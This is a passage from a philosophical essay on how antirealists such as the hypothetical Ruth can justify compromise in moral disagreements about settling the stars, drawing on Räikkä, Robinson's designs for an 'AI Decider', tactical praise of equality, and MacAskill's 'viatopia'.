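The contrast between recommending a procedure and calling it true partly disappears if "true" has a minimal sense, in which calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. In that sense, someone who says that we ought to follow the procedure but refuses to add that this is true takes back the recommendation. If they mean "true" in a more metaphysically demanding sense, their refusal is a point about metaphysics and needn't affect what anyone does about the long-run future. If words such as "fact" also have minimal senses, quasi-realists can use those words too, and can become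 hard to tell from realists. James Dreier calls this development creeping minimalism.

This way of talking is awkward for Ruth, though, because she has said all along that Owen isn't mistaken. If she holds, as a moral view, that suffering deserves 100 times as much weight as happiness, she must now say that this is true and that Owen is wrong to deny it. She could instead keep moral language for fair dealing and treat the weight of 100 as simply something she wants. Then she could say that she and Owen truly owe each other fair terms, and that neither is mistaken about the stars. But she might find it strange to call fairness a moral matter and suffering a matter of taste.

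Ruth also gains no advantage over the sect, whose members can call their own rule true in the same minimal sense. She can now say that they are wrong, but she has no new argument or evidence to offer them.

Siscoe and Schaefer also argue that a noncognitivist can't accept Estlund's reason for requiring truth, which is that obligations depend on it. That seems right about Ayer, who wouldn't have thought truth had anything to do with obligation. It is less convincing about Blackburn. In the minimal sense of "true", "we have no obligation unless the principle is true" means only that we have no obligation unless things are as the principle says, and a quasi-realist like Blackburn can agree with that.

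### Simply wanting the terms

Ruth's simplest answer would be that she doesn't know whether the terms are "just", but she wants them and hopes the stranger will too. *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (Räikkä, 2025) describes the kind of dispute in which this answer would be normal. Someone selling a flat can ask for the price she wants without thinking it is the right price. By contrast, a doctor who thinks medicine A is best for a patient must think that a colleague who prefers medicine B ought to agree with her. If she didn't mind his disagreeing, we would doubt that she really believed A was best.

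People can want very serious things in this way. In another of Räikkä's examples, two friends can meet only on Sunday mornings, when one feels that she should go to church and the other that she should visit her sick mother. Neither has to think that everyone should do the same. They could each give up some Sundays without either having to win an argument about how to spend them. Ruth's conflict with Owen can be like this even though billions of star systems are at stake. If she makes no moral claim, Raz and Estlund have none to challenge. This answer is also the closest to what she has thought from the start.

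The drawback becomes clear if Owen breaks the treaty. Räikkä regards a compromise as a freely accepted moral commitment, which binds the parties as a promise does, even after it stops looking attractive. If Ruth speaks only of what she wants, she can't say that Owen is bound in this way. She can be angry with him, remind him of what he said he wanted, and point out what he stands to lose. She can also keep her own word because she wants to be someone who does, but Owen will need some desire of his own as a reason to keep his.

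Someone who drops moral language shouldn't expect agreement to come more easily as a result. Räikkä doubts that clashes of interest are systematically easier to settle than clashes of principle, although people sometimes advise negotiators to treat the second as the first for that reason. Someone selling a flat may be convinced that her price is the correct one and resent every concession, while two doctors who disagree on principle can agree to try one medicine for three days and then the other for at least six.

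### Does choosing compromise already take a moral side?

Whichever answer Ruth gives, she might hope that the procedure itself is neutral. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson 2023) provides a way to test this. It distinguishes three ways to design a hypothetical all-purpose "AI Decider" whose decisions affect people with conflicting moral views. A moral solution applies some moral theory or principles and largely ignores who believes what. An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence of the moral truth. A compromise solution uses their views as inputs to a method for finding fair or acceptable terms.

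The three designs could produce different results for the original star systems, which each have 98 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. A machine that applied Owen's weights would value each system at 96 and settle them all. One that gave Ruth's and Owen's weights each a 50% chance of being correct, and maximised expected value, would value each system at −3 and settle none. One that gave the siblings equal standing and split the stars between them would settle half.

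Robinson assumes for most of the argument that there are moral facts, but remarks in a note that if there aren't, compromise solutions may be the only ones that make sense. Antirealism does count against the epistemic design, since there would be no moral truth to find. But someone with enough power could still choose a moral design. Ruth could program the machine with her weight of 100 because she wanted to, without thinking that 100 was correct. She needs some further reason to prefer a compromise.

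She would also have to decide what kind of compromise to build in. Robinson assumes that we know everyone the machine's decisions will affect and that each of them has the same weight. This simplification is sensible for comparing the three designs, but it removes much of the dispute between Ruth and Owen. The welfarists' share of a bargain with the ecologists depended heavily on which even-handed starting point the two sides used and on whether the animals had a trustee. A designer has to choose these settings before the bargaining and can't infer them from the weights implied by the finished deal.

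Philosophers who favour fair terms would choose different settings for a bargaining procedure. Rawls held that how strongly citizens want something doesn't determine the weight of their claims. But the ecologists and welfarists could gain from a bargain only because each side cared about some things more than others. So choosing a compromise already involves a view about standing, weights and the disagreement point.

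Robinson treats such a view as a second-order moral claim. Whether the law should require seat belts is a first-order question, and how to decide when people disagree about it is a second-order one. Robinson allows that we could instead call the second a question of rationality. People can disagree about the second question as well, and then about how to settle that disagreement, so whoever designs the machine must start from a procedure that not everyone accepts.

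One argument for compromise is that a decision-maker facing moral disagreement should never presuppose a contested moral claim. Robinson points out that people also contest how to handle disagreement. If that is a moral question, no procedure, including compromise, could satisfy the rule. Estlund found a similar difficulty in Rawls, whose test for premises seemed to need support from outside the test. An antirealist can stop asking for further justification at some point and decide, but she shouldn't call her decision neutral.

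Robinson recommends choosing the design with the least moral risk, which depends on the chance of going morally wrong and how much would be lost. Ruth could understand this as the risk of a future she would hate on reflection. But if she were sure of her weight of 100, she would consider settling half the stars a certain disaster and leaving them all empty risk-free. Minimising risk therefore favours compromise mainly for people who are unsure of their values.

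The procedure can still be neutral in a narrower way. If Ruth and Owen would get the same terms after swapping values, the procedure favours neither of them. This may be all the neutrality they want from each other, but a stranger who speaks for the hens could reasonably ask for more.

### Backing a fair procedure because you expect to win

Suppose Ruth supports an equal say for everyone partly because she expects most people to adopt her view. That alone doesn't make her insincere. In Rawls's overlapping consensus, religious believers and followers of Mill support the same principles for reasons they don't share. Estlund thinks people can sincerely use premises they don't believe, as long as a legitimate rule authorises it, as in a trial. Ruth would be insincere if she said she supported the terms because they were fair but was ready to drop them as soon as her prospects improved.

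Other people can sometimes detect tactical praise of equality by watching what happens when power shifts. With a 20% chance of winning the race, the welfarists get 33.3 points if they bargain from their actual strength and 60.8 if they bargain as equals, so they have a reason to praise equality that is worth 27.5 points to them. With an 80% chance, they would lose 24 points by bargaining as equals. If they stopped praising equality once their chances passed 50%, the ecologists could fairly conclude that the praise had been tactical. It would be good evidence that they meant it if they went on praising equality and kept to equal terms.

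Ruth might be counting on arguments instead of power. Suppose she and Owen agree to a century of free discussion followed by a binding vote on whether to settle all the stars or none, and each is 80% sure of winning. If defeat is worth 0 and complete victory 100, each expects 80 from this plan, compared with 50 from an even split of the stars. Both sign, but their forecasts can't both be right, and the loser will get 0. If optimism was their only reason for signing, the agreement is a modus vivendi that depends on a forecast about arguments, and the loser will have no reason of their own to respect the result.

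A realist in Ruth's place would have one more reason to accept defeat. If she thought that free discussion tended to reveal the moral truth, losing would be some evidence that she had been wrong. Ruth, as an antirealist, can't treat losing as evidence about moral truth. It might teach her something about what she would value after hearing the same arguments, but she could also conclude that most people want something else. Antirealists who choose a procedure in the hope of winning are therefore likely to be less committed to it than realists, unless they also care about its fairness.

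Ruth could at least tell Owen that she supported the vote because she expected to win it. He would lose nothing by hearing this, and he could say the same to her. But if she had chosen the schoolbooks or the voting age because they favoured her side and then called them neutral, she couldn't tell him that without giving him a good reason to withdraw.

### Choosing good conditions before a goal

In 2026 MacAskill proposed that humanity aim for "viatopia", a halfway stage from which people would be likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that an education would help. MacAskill prefers this aim to designing a perfect society, because past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations. He also prefers it to solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks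 that approach gives too little guidance when superintelligent AI could bring many enormous problems at once, including whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

MacAskill takes part of the idea from Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things such as health, wealth and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Because most people think their own arguments are better, this kind of debate will appeal to nearly everyone.

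On this proposal, people could work towards good conditions for choosing a future without first agreeing on the future they want. MacAskill's reason for it is uncertainty, and he doesn't deny that there is a moral truth to discover. People in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would be like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong, so he thinks we should be humble about our own ideas. An antirealist can share his caution if, like Hana, she is unsure what she would value on reflection, but she has less reason to if she is confident of her values. If people's idealised values differ, a society could be on track for several people's near-best futures at once only if they found a way to share resources that nearly satisfied them all.

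Ruth might also doubt that everything on the list is good whatever one's aims. Wealth and technology make it easier to settle the galaxy, and a low risk of catastrophe makes it more likely that somebody will. She has reason to dread all three while each new system is worth −102 to her. They become good by her standards only once the settlers agree to use the gentler design, which makes each system worth 40. The ability to trade and avoid war would help her get that agreement, so she can support that part of the list straight away. She would want the agreement before the abundance arrived, whereas someone who was merely unsure which future was best could welcome the abundance first.
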